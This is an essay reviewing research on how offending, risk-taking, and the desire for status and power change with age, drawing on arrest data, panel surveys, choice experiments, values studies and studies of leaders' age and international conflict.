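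Murder arrests are especially informative because police miss so few killings. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Homicide Age-Crime Curve* (2026) confirms that American murder arrests still peaked in the teens in 2024. But among people accused of homicide between 2022 and 2024, the peak age was 19 for Black Americans, 18 for Hispanic Americans, and 31 for non-Hispanic White Americans. A biological timetable that all humans share seems unlikely to produce a gap of more than a decade within one country.

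In Scotland the curve flattened, but its peak barely moved. Matthews and Minton found that convicted offences among 17-year-old men fell by 63% between 1989 and 2011, while those among 30-year-old men rose by 21%. The average age of the convicted men rose from 26.2 to 30.8, but the most common age only rose from 17 to 18. A peak age can thus barely move despite large changes in the rest of the curve. It can also jump by ten years when a few nearly equal rates change order, so it isn't a very good summary of how people change as they age.

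Nobody has established why recent generations of teenagers offend less. PPIC notes that teenagers' habits changed at about the same time. The share of American 17- and 18-year-olds at school who had drunk at least five drinks in a row in the past two weeks fell from around 30% in the 1990s to 14.6% in 2019. The share of high-school students who spent three or more hours a day on computers or video games at home more than doubled, to 46%, and teenagers spent less time together in person. A boy who stays home has fewer chances to hit anyone, but he could be just as keen to dominate other boys as his father was at that age, and could be trying to do so in online games.

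### Fewer offenders, or fewer offences each

An arrest rate is the number of people arrested per 100,000 multiplied by the average number of arrests for each of them. It could fall with age because most offenders stop or because they all offend less often. Drawing on English and American research, Moffitt wrote in 1993 that the teenage peak comes from a temporary increase in the number of people who offend, not from more offending by a constant few. More than half of active offenders have stopped by their early twenties, and almost 85% of former delinquents have stopped by 28.

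The generational decline in California also comes from fewer people being arrested for a violent felony in a given year. Those arrested in 2019 averaged 1.18 such arrests each, slightly more than the 1.09 to 1.14 in the three decades before 2010.

The share of people who offend can fall while the number of crimes per offender rises. In the study of English teenagers, the share who offended fell after age 14, but those who carried on committed more crimes each year up to age 16. Twenty-seven young people, 4% of the sample, accounted for nearly half of the 15,970 crimes that the whole group reported.

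### Moffitt's two kinds of offender

Moffitt proposed that the curve combines two groups. Life-course-persistent offenders behave antisocially from early childhood into middle age. They make up fewer than 10% of males, and Moffitt traces their behaviour to problems in brain development, made worse by poverty, neglect or harsh parenting. Adolescence-limited offenders, who are much more numerous, start around puberty, when they are physically mature but still lack adult rights and responsibilities. Breaking rules shows independence from their parents and impresses their friends. When adult life offers better ways to get what they want, they can take them because they had ordinary childhoods and usually have the necessary education and relationships.

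The main evidence comes from 1,037 children born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. About 5% of the boys scored above average for antisocial behaviour at every one of seven assessments between the ages of 3 and 15, and parents, teachers and the boys themselves all rated them as very antisocial. Between 11 and 15, about a third of the sample also became delinquent. By 15 these newcomers broke as many kinds of law, and as often, as the boys who had been in trouble since preschool, so a researcher who first met them at that age could not have told the groups apart.

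The life-course-persistent and adolescence-limited groups did separate later, but less cleanly than their names suggest. Moffitt's 2018 review reports that 55% of the life-course-persistent men were convicted of a crime between the ages of 26 and 38, compared with 30% of the adolescence-limited men and 18% of all men in the study. *Mid-life outcomes of young people's antisocial behavior* similarly found that, in a British cohort born in 1970, people whose antisocial behaviour began in adolescence still had a raised risk of arrest at 46. Some researchers now say "adolescent-onset" instead of "adolescence-limited" for this reason, as *Do Conduct Problem Pathways Differ for Black and Minority Ethnic Children* explains.

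Life-course-persistent offenders may not offend for life. Moffitt cites a study that followed American reform-school boys to age 70, in which offending fell steeply with age among all the men, and even chronic offenders rarely offended late in life. But a Dutch study of more than 5,000 offenders found a small group who were still regularly being convicted in their seventies. Moffitt counts more than 100 longitudinal studies that fit the taxonomy, but many of them used statistical methods that group people by the course of their offending, and these methods can produce groups even when people vary continuously. The studies give good evidence that people differ greatly in when they stop offending, but weaker evidence that offenders fall into distinct types.

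If Moffitt is even roughly right, most people who offend do so for a few years and stop, while a few carry on for decades. So although the average 30-year-old has calmed down, the smooth fall in the curve does not describe many individual lives.

### Testing why people stop

Hirschi and Gottfredson's claim that nothing sociologists measure can explain the fall in crime with age went largely untested for 30 years. ASU News' *Age and the decline in crime* describes a test published in 2013 by the criminologists Gary Sweeten and Alex Piquero and the psychologist Laurence Steinberg. They used data on 1,300 serious young offenders in Phoenix and Philadelphia, whom researchers had interviewed repeatedly over seven years, from about age 16. The interviews covered 40 things that might change as the offenders grew up.

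The method compares how much crime falls with age before and after holding these changes constant. Suppose offences fall from 10 a year at 15 to 4 a year at 25, but would have fallen only to 7 if everyone's friends had stayed equally delinquent. Then changes in friends account for half of the fall. Sweeten and colleagues calculated such a share for each theory by itself:

| What changed | Share of the fall in crime from 15 to 25 |
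|---|---|
| Delinquent friends, peer pressure and gangs | 49% |
| Strains such as homelessness and being a victim of crime | 40% |
| Ties and supervision, such as relationships, children, school and probation | 26% |
| Psychological maturity, such as impulse control | 24% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because the changes overlap. A young man who leaves a gang has fewer delinquent friends and is also less likely to get stabbed. Together, the measures accounted for 69% of the fall. Sweeten had expected them to account for all of it.

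The result refutes the claim that the fall is inexplicable, if explaining it means finding things that change along with it. It is less clear whether those things cause people to stop. Someone who has decided to give up stealing will probably also stop seeing friends who steal, in which case the change in friends is a result of giving up crime. The remaining 31% may not be a direct effect of ageing, because it includes anything the interviews measured badly or left out. I trust the ranking more than the exact shares. Friends mattered about twice as much as the ties to partners, children and school that informal social control theory emphasises, although the study ended at age 25, before many people marry and have children.

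Another proposed explanation is that young people commit more crime because they are poorer. Brown and Males argued this in 2011 from Californian figures on arrests, poverty and population, and concluded that the adolescent peak was not due to development at all. Their data described whole age groups, so it could show that poorer age groups have more arrests, but not that the poorer people in each group commit the crimes, or that a teenager with a 40-year-old's income would behave like a 40-year-old. *The age-crime curve in adolescence and early adulthood* (2013) used a national survey that had recorded individuals' crimes and economic circumstances several times, and concluded that differences in economic status between ages do not explain the curve. The later Californian figures also count against Brown and Males. By 2016 the violent felony arrest rate for 18-year-olds had fallen below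 the rate for 35-year-olds, although 18-year-olds were surely still poorer.

### How much arrests reveal about dominance

Only some crimes, such as beating up a rival in front of friends, have much to do with dominance. The curve for all arrests also includes drug possession, thefts by people who may just want the goods, and much else, so a peak at 18 or 32 is very weak evidence about dominance. Murder, robbery and assault are more relevant, but their age patterns differ. American murders and robberies suggest that the readiness to use extreme force is greatest in youth. South Korean assaults, which peak in the late forties, suggest the opposite, and American aggravated assault has also been shifting toward older ages.

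Hirschi and Gottfredson (1986) argued in *Distinction Between Crime and Criminality* that a person's tendency towards crime probably stays the same through life, while the number of crimes they commit falls for biological reasons. On this view, a man could lose the strength and energy for fighting as he aged without losing any of his desire to come out on top.

In the Dunedin study's personality tests, the adolescence-limited boys came across as willing to dominate others if necessary to get ahead, while the life-course-persistent boys came across as impulsive, hostile and suspicious. The first group, whose attitude to dominance was more calculating, mostly gave up crime and went on to have better jobs and more stable families. Their conviction records can't show whether they stopped wanting to dominate people or found better opportunities to do so at work than on the street.

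South Korea's late peak for fraud fits the count of business crimes in *The New York Times*, where the offenders were most often in their forties. But Korean fraud arrests cover much more than executives' crimes, and cheating people is not the same as dominating them. Arrest records also miss much of older people's dominance-seeking because it is legal. Police may arrest a 17-year-old boy who fights for status at school, but not a 50-year-old manager who seeks the same thing by frightening his staff into obedience.

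## Surveys and choice experiments on risk

Arrest records cover only the minority of people who are ever arrested, but almost everyone can answer a survey question about their willingness to take risks. In a typical example, the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has surveyed the same households since 1984, asks respondents to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and then to rate it separately for driving, money, leisure, work, health and dealings with other people. Psychologists call this self-rated willingness risk-taking propensity. The ratings cover the legal risks that arrest records miss, but they depend on how well people know themselves and on what they count as a risk.

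### How much self-rated willingness declines

The 26 samples in *Life-Course Trajectories of Risk-Taking Propensity* come from surveys that asked the same people such questions at least three times. For each sample, the researchers estimated how much willingness to take risks changes per decade of age, then averaged the estimates. The results appear to be in standard deviations (one standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a person's answer and the average).

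| Area of life | Samples | Average decline per decade of age |
|---|---|---|
| General | 9 | 0.074 |
| Health | 3 | 0.084 |
| Driving | 3 | 0.103 |
| Finance | 20 | 0.113 |
| Recreation | 3 | 0.164 |
| Work | 3 | 0.172 |

These declines are small. A drop of 0.074 standard deviations per decade puts the average 70-year-old 0.37 standard deviations below the average 20-year-old. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen 20-year-old will be more willing to take risks than a randomly chosen 70-year-old about 60% of the time. Even for risks at work, where the decline is steepest, a 20-year-old will be more willing than a 60-year-old only about 69% of the time. The decline is clearly steeper for work than for health, driving and finance, but the estimates for those three are too uncertain to rank.

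Women rate themselves about a quarter of a standard deviation below men on the general risk question, a gap as large as that between people 33 years apart in age. But men's and women's ratings decline with age at practically the same rate. This fits poorly with the young male syndrome, since a drive that evolved for competition between young men should fade more in men than in women. Ratings for financial risk fit the theory a little better, declining by 0.13 per decade in men and 0.10 in women.

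The general decline also varies across samples, with a standard deviation of 0.037, half the size of the average decline. Neither the continent nor the year of the survey explains this variation.

Although the samples are longitudinal, these figures only partly measure how individuals change. The statistical model has a single term for age, so it combines the change in each respondent over the years of the survey with the difference between, for example, a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old respondent. Most surveys cover a much wider range of ages than of years, so most of the information probably comes from comparing different people. The general decline remained when the researchers checked whether people who were over 60 at their first interview differed from the rest, but dividing respondents into two age groups is a crude test for differences between generations.

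### Following the same Germans for ten years

*Stability and Change in Risk-Taking Propensity Across the Adult Lifespan* (Josef, Richter and colleagues, 2016) separately examined differences between age groups and changes in the same people over time. It used answers to the general question from 44,076 members of the German panel, aged 18 to 85, who were surveyed up to nine times between 2004 and 2014. People ten years older rated their willingness to take risks 0.17 points lower on average, with the steepest difference between ages 20 and 30. Individuals also became more cautious over time, at roughly the rate the differences between age groups suggest, at least until about 60.

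Among 11,903 people, changes in risk-taking differed by area of life. Individuals became more cautious at work and in their leisure time. They barely changed over ten years in finance (−0.049), health (−0.006) and dealings with other people (+0.009), although older respondents were more cautious than younger ones in these areas. People of all ages became more willing to take risks when driving. Josef and colleagues speculate that they had grown more confident in their skill.

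They conclude that the two comparisons roughly agree, with driving the only substantial exception. That is fair for finance and health before about 55, because the younger age groups hardly differ there. It is harder to accept for dealings with other people, where ratings are 0.16 points lower for each extra decade of age. As in the first section's invented table, either each generation is bolder than the one before, or ageing makes people more cautious while changing times cancel the effect.

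Deaths and dropouts make it harder to tell how risk-taking changes after 60. If bold people die younger or stop answering surveys, the 80-year-olds who remain may have been cautious all their lives. Josef and colleagues suspect this because the differences between the oldest age groups are larger than the changes within them.

Gregory Samanez-Larkin, who worked on the study, said in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Risk-Taking Propensity Changes, Especially in Young Adulthood and in Older Age* that people too often assume a dramatic change with age. The German figures support his view, since women rated themselves 0.81 points below men, nearly five times the difference associated with a decade of age.

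### Flatter declines in harder places

*Propensity for Risk Taking Across the Life Span and Around the Globe* (Mata, Josef and Hertwig, 2016) compared 77 countries using 147,118 responses to the World Values Survey. Respondents were aged 15 to 99 and rated their propensity to take part in adventurous and risky activities, according to Serious Science's *Researchers found a connection between the levels of hardship in the country*. This propensity declined with age in the vast majority of countries. In countries with greater hardship, indicated for example by high infant mortality, people reported more risk-taking and the decline was less steep.

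People who live hard lives often become frail earlier, so if biological ageing alone made people cautious, we might expect hardship to steepen the decline in risk-taking with age. Hardship instead flattens the decline, which counts against a purely biological account. The late peak of assaults in South Korea counts against such an account of crime in the same way.

A biological account in which people respond to their circumstances is still possible. Mata and colleagues propose that hardship acts as a cue to keep competing, because where resources stay scarce throughout life, competing for them is still worthwhile at 50. Daly and Wilson explain homicide in Chicago with similar reasoning. A simpler explanation, which needs no evolved strategy, is that a 60-year-old without a pension may have to take risks that a German civil servant of the same age can avoid.

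The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and generational differences could also affect the slopes. PsyPost's *Study of 77 countries examines how hardship impacts risk taking* (2016) lists Germany and Russia among the countries where willingness to take risks falls with age. The oldest people in both countries grew up during or just after a devastating war, and the youngest after the Cold War.

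### Choosing between a lottery and a sure sum

People can call themselves risk-takers in a survey without consequence, so economists often prefer to watch them choose between options, sometimes with real money. Josef and colleagues report one such task, which 433 people in Germany did at home on an interviewer's computer. They could play a lottery with an even chance of €300 or nothing, or take a sure sum. The sure sum started at zero and rose by €10 each time they chose the lottery, up to €190. One participant in seven was paid based on one of their choices, so everyone had a reason to choose what they really preferred.

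The lottery pays €150 on average. Suppose someone prefers it to a sure €80 but would rather have a sure €90. By taking the €90, she gives up €60 on average to avoid the uncertainty, so economists would call her risk-averse. People aged 18 to 30 switched to the sure sum at €93.60 on average and people aged 70 to 85 at €44.70, so both groups were risk-averse, but the older group was much more so.

A second task measured willingness to take a risk on another person's generosity. Each of 646 people received ten points, worth €1 each if they kept them. Any points they gave to an anonymous partner were worth €2 each to the partner, who could give something back on the same terms. People of different ages behaved much alike in this game.

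The large fall in the lottery task is unusual. *Measuring Risk Preference* (Bagaïni, 2023) summarises a meta-analysis of published studies in which people of different ages made choices involving money. The average correlation between age and risk-taking was −0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.02, so there may be no decline. Recalculating the average after each new study showed that it came close to zero very early and stayed there, so more studies of the same kind seem unlikely to change it.

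An average near zero could hide effects that differ between tasks. Participants in the German lottery know the odds, but in other tasks they have to learn them from experience. In one common task, players pump up a simulated balloon without knowing when it will burst. They earn money with every pump but lose it if the balloon bursts.

Age differences in such a task may be differences in learning. Suppose that most beginners stop pumping too early and would earn more by carrying on. Someone who learns slowly will keep stopping early and look cautious. In another game, where a tempting option loses money in the long run, the same person will keep choosing that option and look reckless. If older people learn more slowly, they could seem more cautious than the young in the first game and bolder in the second, with the same appetite for risk in both.

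Josef and colleagues cite earlier meta-analyses that found larger age differences in tasks that require learning than in gambles with stated odds. Bagaïni reports no such difference between the two kinds of task in the newer meta-analysis. This weakens the case that learning generally affects age differences, though opposite effects in different tasks could cancel out in the combined results.

The distinction between gains and losses has held up better. A choice about gains might be between €50 for certain and a coin toss for €100. A choice about losses might be between losing €50 for certain and a coin toss that costs either €100 or nothing. Someone who simply dislikes uncertainty should avoid both coin tosses. In the newer meta-analysis, as in earlier work, older people took fewer risks than younger people when only gains were at stake, but not across risky choices as a whole.

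That pattern suggests that older people care less about a big win, not that they dislike risk more. It might also explain the German result, since that lottery offered only gains. Some researchers, including those who ran a large smartphone gambling study, attribute the change to falling dopamine levels, which a later section discusses.

### Why the measures disagree

Perhaps choice tasks show so little decline because they are poor measures of risk preference. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined 358 measures, using surveys of 579,114 people. They sorted the measures into self-ratings of willingness to take risks, reports of how often people do risky things, and choice tasks.

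They then estimated each kind's reliability, which is the share of the differences between people's scores that is not due to random error. They also calculated how strongly different measures correlated.

| Kind of measure | Example | Reliability | Average correlation with others of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ratings | General willingness to take risks | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported habits | Alcoholic drinks in the past week | 0.60 | 0.21 |
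| Choice tasks | Lotteries, balloon pumping | 0.25 | 0.20 |

About three quarters of the variation in a typical choice task is noise, so someone who gambles more than her neighbour today may well gamble less than him next month. For reported habits, retest reliability ranges from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks such as breaking the law.

In the German panel, people's answers to the general question correlated at 0.45 to 0.53 with their own answers five or ten years later. Because self-ratings have a reliability of about 0.61, the correlation could hardly have been higher than 0.61 even if nobody had changed. Most of the real differences between people therefore seem to have lasted. They lasted best in middle age, and less well among people under 30 or over 70.

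Different kinds of measures, such as self-ratings, choice tasks and reported habits, have average correlations of only about 0.1 or less with each other. Noise cannot explain correlations this low. If two measures with reliabilities r₁ and r₂ capture the same trait, their expected correlation is √(r₁ × r₂). That is 0.39 for self-ratings and choice tasks, and 0.60 for self-ratings and reported habits, which are both fairly reliable. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that differences in reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. Whether the two measures were of the same kind and concerned the same area of life mattered much more.

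They suggest several reasons. Habits depend on opportunity as well as taste, so someone who likes risk but has no car can't drive recklessly. An alcoholic may also drink heavily without liking risk. Choice tasks may partly test how well people handle numbers, and their strict rules may leave little room for personality to show. Nearly all of these tasks involve money, so they may reveal little about people who fight or climb mountains.

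Noise may explain part of the missing age effect in choice tasks, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. Self-rated willingness to take financial risks falls by 0.113 standard deviations per decade. If ages have a standard deviation of 14 years, as in the German panel, that is a correlation with age of about −0.16. Dividing by √0.61 to remove the noise in self-ratings gives −0.20. A choice task that measured the same trait with a reliability of 0.25 should then show a correlation of about −0.20 × √0.25, or −0.10. The actual average is −0.02, and its confidence interval only reaches −0.06. This rough calculation suggests that the tasks measure something else, which changes less with age.

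### Whether there is one appetite for risk to decline

Measures of risk-taking can all decline with age even if a high score on one only weakly predicts a high score on another. Smoking, speeding and gambling, for example, could each become less common with age for separate reasons, so a fall in all three would not show that a single appetite for risk had shrunk.

The best evidence for a single appetite for risk comes from the German panel. People who became more willing to take risks in one area of life tended to become more willing in others, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.72. These changes were also related to changes in personality, such as openness to experience, but not to changes in income. Something general does seem to be changing, but because people rated themselves, it could partly be their self-image or how they use a scale from 0 to 10.

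The evidence supports only the claim that, in most countries, older adults describe themselves as somewhat less willing to take risks than younger adults do. A broader claim that risk appetite itself declines would have to explain why it declines so little when people choose between gambles, and why people who call themselves bold often do not take the gambles. These measures also reveal little about dominance, because few of them involve risking anything to gain rank over someone else.

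Such shallow slopes also make a language model's implied age very sensitive to small differences in its answers. On the German scale, willingness to take risks falls by 0.17 points per decade of age, so a model that rated its own willingness at 5 instead of 4.5 would seem almost 30 years younger. In a country with a flatter decline, the same half point would correspond to even more years. On a choice task where the average person gambles equally at every age, the model's choices could not indicate an age.

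## Status and power: surveys of motives and the conduct of leaders

A woman who has stopped taking chances with her savings may still want to run the company. Psychologists have studied whether people care less about rank as they age by asking them what they want and value, and by counting how often power comes up in stories they invent. Political scientists have compared the conduct of older and younger leaders.

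### Three motives for wanting power

*The dominance, prestige, and leadership account of social power motives* (Suessenbach, Loughnan and colleagues, 2019) divides the desire for power into three motives. The dominance motive is a desire to coerce others into doing what one wants. The prestige motive is a desire for admiration and respect, mainly for one's skills and knowledge. The leadership motive is a desire to take responsibility in a group and direct it towards a common goal. The researchers began with 57 questionnaire items and settled on six for each motive, which people rate on a six-point scale.

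In a sample of 400 people, the three motives correlated with one another at between 0.39 and 0.53, so people who want one kind of power tend to want the others too. But the dominance motive correlated at 0.54 with verbal aggression and 0.35 with anger, while the leadership motive correlated at only 0.21 with verbal aggression and not at all with anger. Among full-time workers, people with a stronger leadership motive tended to hold higher positions, with a correlation of 0.28 in the United States and 0.47 in Britain. Neither of the other motives predicted a worker's position once the analysis took all three into account.

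Suessenbach and colleagues also had people divide £3 with a stranger. Participants with a strong dominance motive gave somewhat less after two other strangers had apparently given them nothing (a correlation of −0.17). The other two motives did not predict how much people gave.

Many older questionnaires labelled "power" or "dominance" mostly measure the wish to lead. The leadership motive correlated at 0.85 with an established power questionnaire and at 0.89 with a widely used dominance questionnaire. If scores on such a questionnaire rise with age, older people may be more eager to lead, but not necessarily more eager to threaten others.

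### Whether people outgrow the wish for respect

Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?*, argue that people want status at every age. They define status as respect, admiration and voluntary deference from others, which is close to prestige. In their view, a fundamental motive must affect people's well-being, lead them to pursue its goal, operate in people of all kinds, and not merely serve some other motive. They find that the desire for status meets all four criteria. For example, people with more status are happier even when researchers control for how well others accept them, so people don't seem to want status just to belong.

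The evidence shows that status matters to adolescents as well as adults, but not that the desire for it stays equally strong throughout life. Similarly, people of all ages need to eat, but a 17-year-old boy usually eats more than his grandfather. The older Dutch workers in El Khawli and colleagues' study had weaker status motives than the younger ones, which is compatible with Anderson and colleagues' findings.

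Having status may also make people want it more. Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told randomly chosen participants in a negotiation that their industry held them in high regard. These participants then cared more than others about whether their opponent showed them respect. In another study, people were willing to pay more to avoid losing status than to gain it. If these findings hold at work, someone promoted throughout middle age could become more concerned with status even if ageing itself reduced that concern, and a senior manager might seem content with her rank until somebody threatens it.

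### What 80,000 quiz-takers valued

Comparing the strength of these desires at different ages requires many people to answer the same questions. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues, 2025) uses responses to an online quiz in *TIME* magazine that told people which Star Wars characters shared their values. The quiz described 20 people, two for each of the ten values in Schwartz's theory, and asked respondents how similar they were to each one. The analysis covers 80,814 respondents aged 18 to 75. Their average age was only 27.5, and some ages had as few as 25 respondents, so the study provides little evidence about old age.

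The researchers used people's values to predict their age, with separate analyses for broad groups of values, the ten values, and the 20 items. Power and achievement form the group that Schwartz calls self-enhancement. The table shows how many years a person's predicted age rises or falls if they score one unit higher (apparently one standard deviation).

| Predictor | Difference in predicted age, in years |
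|---|---|
| Self-enhancement (achievement and power together) | −1.10 |
| Achievement | −2.47 |
| Item: being successful | −2.42 |
| Item: getting ahead | −0.22 |
| Power | +1.00 |
| Item: being a leader | +0.99 |
| Item: being in charge | +0.03 (no clear link) |

Each figure holds the other values in the same model constant. The figure for power means that, among people who care equally about achievement and the eight remaining values, those who care more about power tend to be older. The figures therefore don't show that people, on average, care less about achievement and more about power as they age.

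The difference matters because people who value power probably tend to value achievement too. Suppose these were the only two values, both measured in standard deviations, with a correlation of r. People who scored one unit higher on power would score r units higher on achievement on average. If achievement were not held constant, they would be 1.00 − 2.47r years older on average. With an r of 0.5, this is −0.24, so people who care more about power would be slightly younger, despite the positive figure in the table. The link with age would disappear at an r of about 0.4.

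This calculation is only an illustration, because the real model includes eight more values. But such a reversal does occur elsewhere in the data. Average scores for self-transcendence (concern for other people and the wider world) rise with age, yet when the model holds the other groups of values constant, higher self-transcendence predicts an age 0.89 years lower.

Older people therefore put more weight on leading and less on success than younger people with otherwise similar values, which suggests a change in the balance between these two kinds of ambition. The item about success describes someone who likes to impress other people, which sounds like the prestige motive, while the item about being a leader is closer to the leadership motive. Being in charge, which is arguably nearest to control over others, has no clear link with age.

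These patterns are weak. All 20 items together explain about 12% of the variation in age. Given two random respondents, the model picks the older one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Gvirtz and colleagues found the same patterns when they repeated the analysis with equal numbers of people from four age groups between 18 and 50, so the findings don't depend on the large number of people in their twenties. But the study is cross-sectional, and people who grew up with social media might care more about impressing others all their lives.

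### Following people's values over time

Smallenbroek and Stanciu summarise three longitudinal studies that could help separate the effects of ageing from those of generation. The clearest support for a decline in self-enhancement, which combines power and achievement, comes from Germany, where researchers followed one sample from 1999 to 2017 and another from 1990 to 2016. It gradually became less important to people, and their values changed less as they got older. Because power and achievement were combined, the result does not show whether one fell more than the other.

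An earlier study of the Dutch panel that Smallenbroek and Stanciu used found no change in achievement values within individuals between 2008 and 2020. It also found that younger generations cared less about achievement than people born between 1925 and 1945. If generations differ this way elsewhere, the difference would reduce the age gap among the quiz-takers, where the young cared more. But the study included only the 1,599 people who took part every year, who may not be typical. The panel's questions also differed from the quiz's. Smallenbroek and Stanciu's achievement scale for this panel combines a sense of accomplishment, social recognition and being intellectual, and people could easily stop wanting to impress others while still wanting to accomplish something.

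In New Zealand, adults aged 25 to 75 rated self-enhancement lower in 2012 than in 2009, and the drop was larger among older people. Their ratings of the other three groups of values also fell, including concern for others and attachment to tradition and security. The drop in self-enhancement may therefore not show that ambition fades. People may have become less inclined to rate anything highly, perhaps because they had answered the questions before.

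One way to deal with this problem is to subtract a person's average rating from each of their ratings. Suppose a woman rates achievement at 5 when her average for all values is 4.5, and three years later rates it at 4.5 when her average is 4. Her rating has dropped by half a point, but achievement is still half a point above her average, so its importance relative to her other values hasn't changed. Smallenbroek and Stanciu used these relative scores, while the New Zealand study used the raw ratings. Older and younger participants in the New Zealand study also did not differ in self-enhancement when compared at the same time, which makes a large effect of ageing less likely.

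### Power in invented stories

Some psychologists doubt that people can report their deepest motives, so they ask participants to write stories about ambiguous pictures, such as one of a ship's captain talking to another man. Trained coders count themes of power, achievement and affiliation (the wish for friendly relationships) in the stories. A high power score indicates a need to have an impact on others, which can include teaching or advising them as well as giving orders.

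Denzinger and Brandstätter (2018), in *Stability of and Changes in Implicit Motives*, review this research. These are the cross-sectional results for power:

| Sample | Ages | Power motive |
|---|---|---|
| 735 people | 20 to 80 | Lower in older people |
| 153 people | 25–40 and 65–87 | Lower in the older group |
| 428 college students | 18 to 36 | Slightly lower with age (correlation −0.11) |
| 201 people | 20 to 66 | No significant link |
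| 108 people | 18–32 and 54–86 | No significant link |
| American national surveys, 1957 and 1976 | 21–34, 35–54 and 55 or over | Hope of power highest in men aged 35–54 |

More of these studies show a decline than an increase, but they don't show that power in particular loses its appeal. In the study of 735 people, older people also scored lower on achievement and affiliation. The paper suggests that older people react less strongly to emotional rewards in general and that hormonal changes contribute. Like the New Zealand respondents, the older people in this study might have scored lower on everything without changing their priorities.

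The peak among middle-aged American men suggests that the power motive may rise before it falls. A single generation with an unusual desire for power is unlikely to explain the peak, because the men aged 35 to 54 in 1957 were born between about 1903 and 1922, and those in 1976 between about 1922 and 1941. Middle age is also when many men of that period would have had the most authority at work and at home.

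A study of 62 college-educated women suggests that work may affect the power motive. Over 14 years, the motive increased among those whose jobs involved influencing others, such as teaching and psychotherapy, and decreased among those whose jobs did not. The women were not randomly assigned to their jobs, so those who were becoming more interested in power may have chosen such work. Still, the result fits the negotiation experiment, in which telling people that they had status made them care more about it. Another study followed 48 people for ten years and found that the power motive fell in men but not in women.

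Small studies like these are weak evidence because story scores are so unstable. According to a meta-analysis that Denzinger and Brandstätter cite, the correlation between people's scores on two occasions is about 0.71 when the tests are a day apart and 0.25 when they are ten years apart. If we treat the one-day figure as the measure's reliability, dividing 0.25 by 0.71 gives an estimated correlation of 0.35 between people's true motives ten years apart. The same calculation for the German question about willingness to take risks gives more than 0.7. Either the power motive changes a lot over a decade, or the stories measure something more temporary than a motive.

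### Narcissism

Narcissism also seems to be lower in older adults. PsyPost's *Narcissism is lower in older adults compared to younger adults* (2023) describes research by Weidmann and colleagues, who found that the several questionnaires they used measured distinct aspects of narcissism. One, a short version of a longer questionnaire, separates admiration (the wish to seem special) from rivalry (the tendency to put others down).

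What a decline in narcissism would mean for the desire for power depends on whether admiration or rivalry declines. In Suessenbach and colleagues' study, admiration correlated about equally with the dominance, prestige and leadership motives, at 0.55 to 0.58. Rivalry correlated at 0.64 with dominance, 0.31 with prestige and 0.16 with leadership. If older people are mainly lower in rivalry, they probably have less desire to dominate others, whereas if they are mainly lower in admiration, any of the three motives could be weaker. Either way, lower narcissism need not conflict with the quiz-takers' results on leadership, because many people who want to lead are not especially narcissistic.

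Gvirtz and colleagues mention that psychologists have also begun to study how Machiavellianism, a willingness to manipulate others for one's own ends, differs with age. A decline in Machiavellianism would be better evidence of weaker dominance-seeking than a decline in the wish to seem special.

### Older leaders and war

Questionnaires mostly reach people with little power. Vaughan-Johnston, Imtiaz and colleagues (2021) expect older adults to hold more positions of influence as populations age (*Age Differences in Leadership Positions Across Cultures*), so it matters whether people in those positions become more restrained as they get older. If they do, countries with older leaders should get into fewer conflicts.

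In *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, Horowitz, McDermott and Stam (2005) examined more than 100,000 pairs of states between 1875 and 2002. They found that older leaders were generally more likely both to start and to escalate militarised disputes, in which a state threatens or uses military force against another. In personalist regimes, where one person holds most of the power, the relative risk of conflict instead declined as the leader's age increased.

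However, voters and parties do not choose leaders at random. In experiments in *The General Age of Leadership* (Spisak, 2012), people preferred older-looking leaders when their group was in conflict with another. If countries in danger tend to choose older leaders, those leaders will face more disputes, even if they handle them more peacefully than younger leaders would.

An invented example shows how large this distortion could be. Suppose that 100 countries face a serious threat and 100 do not. An older leader reduces the chance of a dispute from 40% to 30% in the threatened countries and from 10% to 5% in the safe ones. But threatened countries choose older leaders much more often than safe ones do.

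| Countries | Disputes under older leaders | Disputes under younger leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 100 threatened | 24 of 80 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| 100 safe | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All 200 | 25 of 100 (25%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

In this example, older leaders make disputes less likely everywhere, but someone who saw only the last row would conclude that they are more warlike.

Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2023), in *Leader age and international conflict*, tried to avoid this problem by studying close elections between candidates who differed greatly in age. A country where the older candidate wins by 30 points may be very different from one where the younger candidate does. But if the result depends on a few thousand votes, the weather on polling day could change the winner, so countries that narrowly elect the older candidate should be similar, on average, to countries that narrowly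 elect the younger one.

This method is called a regression discontinuity design. Researchers plot how much conflict follows each election against the older candidate's margin of victory, which is negative if the older candidate lost. They fit one line to the elections the older candidate won and another to those the older candidate lost, then measure the gap between the two lines where the margin is zero. Threatened countries may favour older candidates overall, but this should make the lines slope, not create a jump at zero. If the invented example had equal numbers of close elections in threatened and safe countries, disputes would follow 17.5% of the older candidates' wins and 25% of the younger candidates' wins, so the comparison would correctly show fewer disputes under older leaders.

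In the real elections, countries were much less likely to engage in military conflict when the older candidate narrowly won. That study covers only governments with competitive elections, while Horowitz and colleagues found the largest effect of age in regimes between democracy and dictatorship. This difference can't fully explain the disagreement, because the general pattern Horowitz and colleagues found also held in democracies. The more likely explanation is that democracies choose older leaders when they expect trouble. For democracies, the close elections are better evidence of what happens when an older candidate takes office.

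### Why an older leader might behave differently

Even a perfect study of close elections would not isolate the effect of a leader's age. Bertoli and Hazlett (2025), in *Seeing Like a District*, explain that the method estimates the effect of electing one type of candidate instead of another, including everything else that tends to differ between them. Older candidates may have more experience or belong to different parties. A 40-year-old who almost defeats a 70-year-old former minister may be unusually driven, even for a 40-year-old politician. The two candidates also belong to different generations, so the older one may remember a war that the younger one does not.

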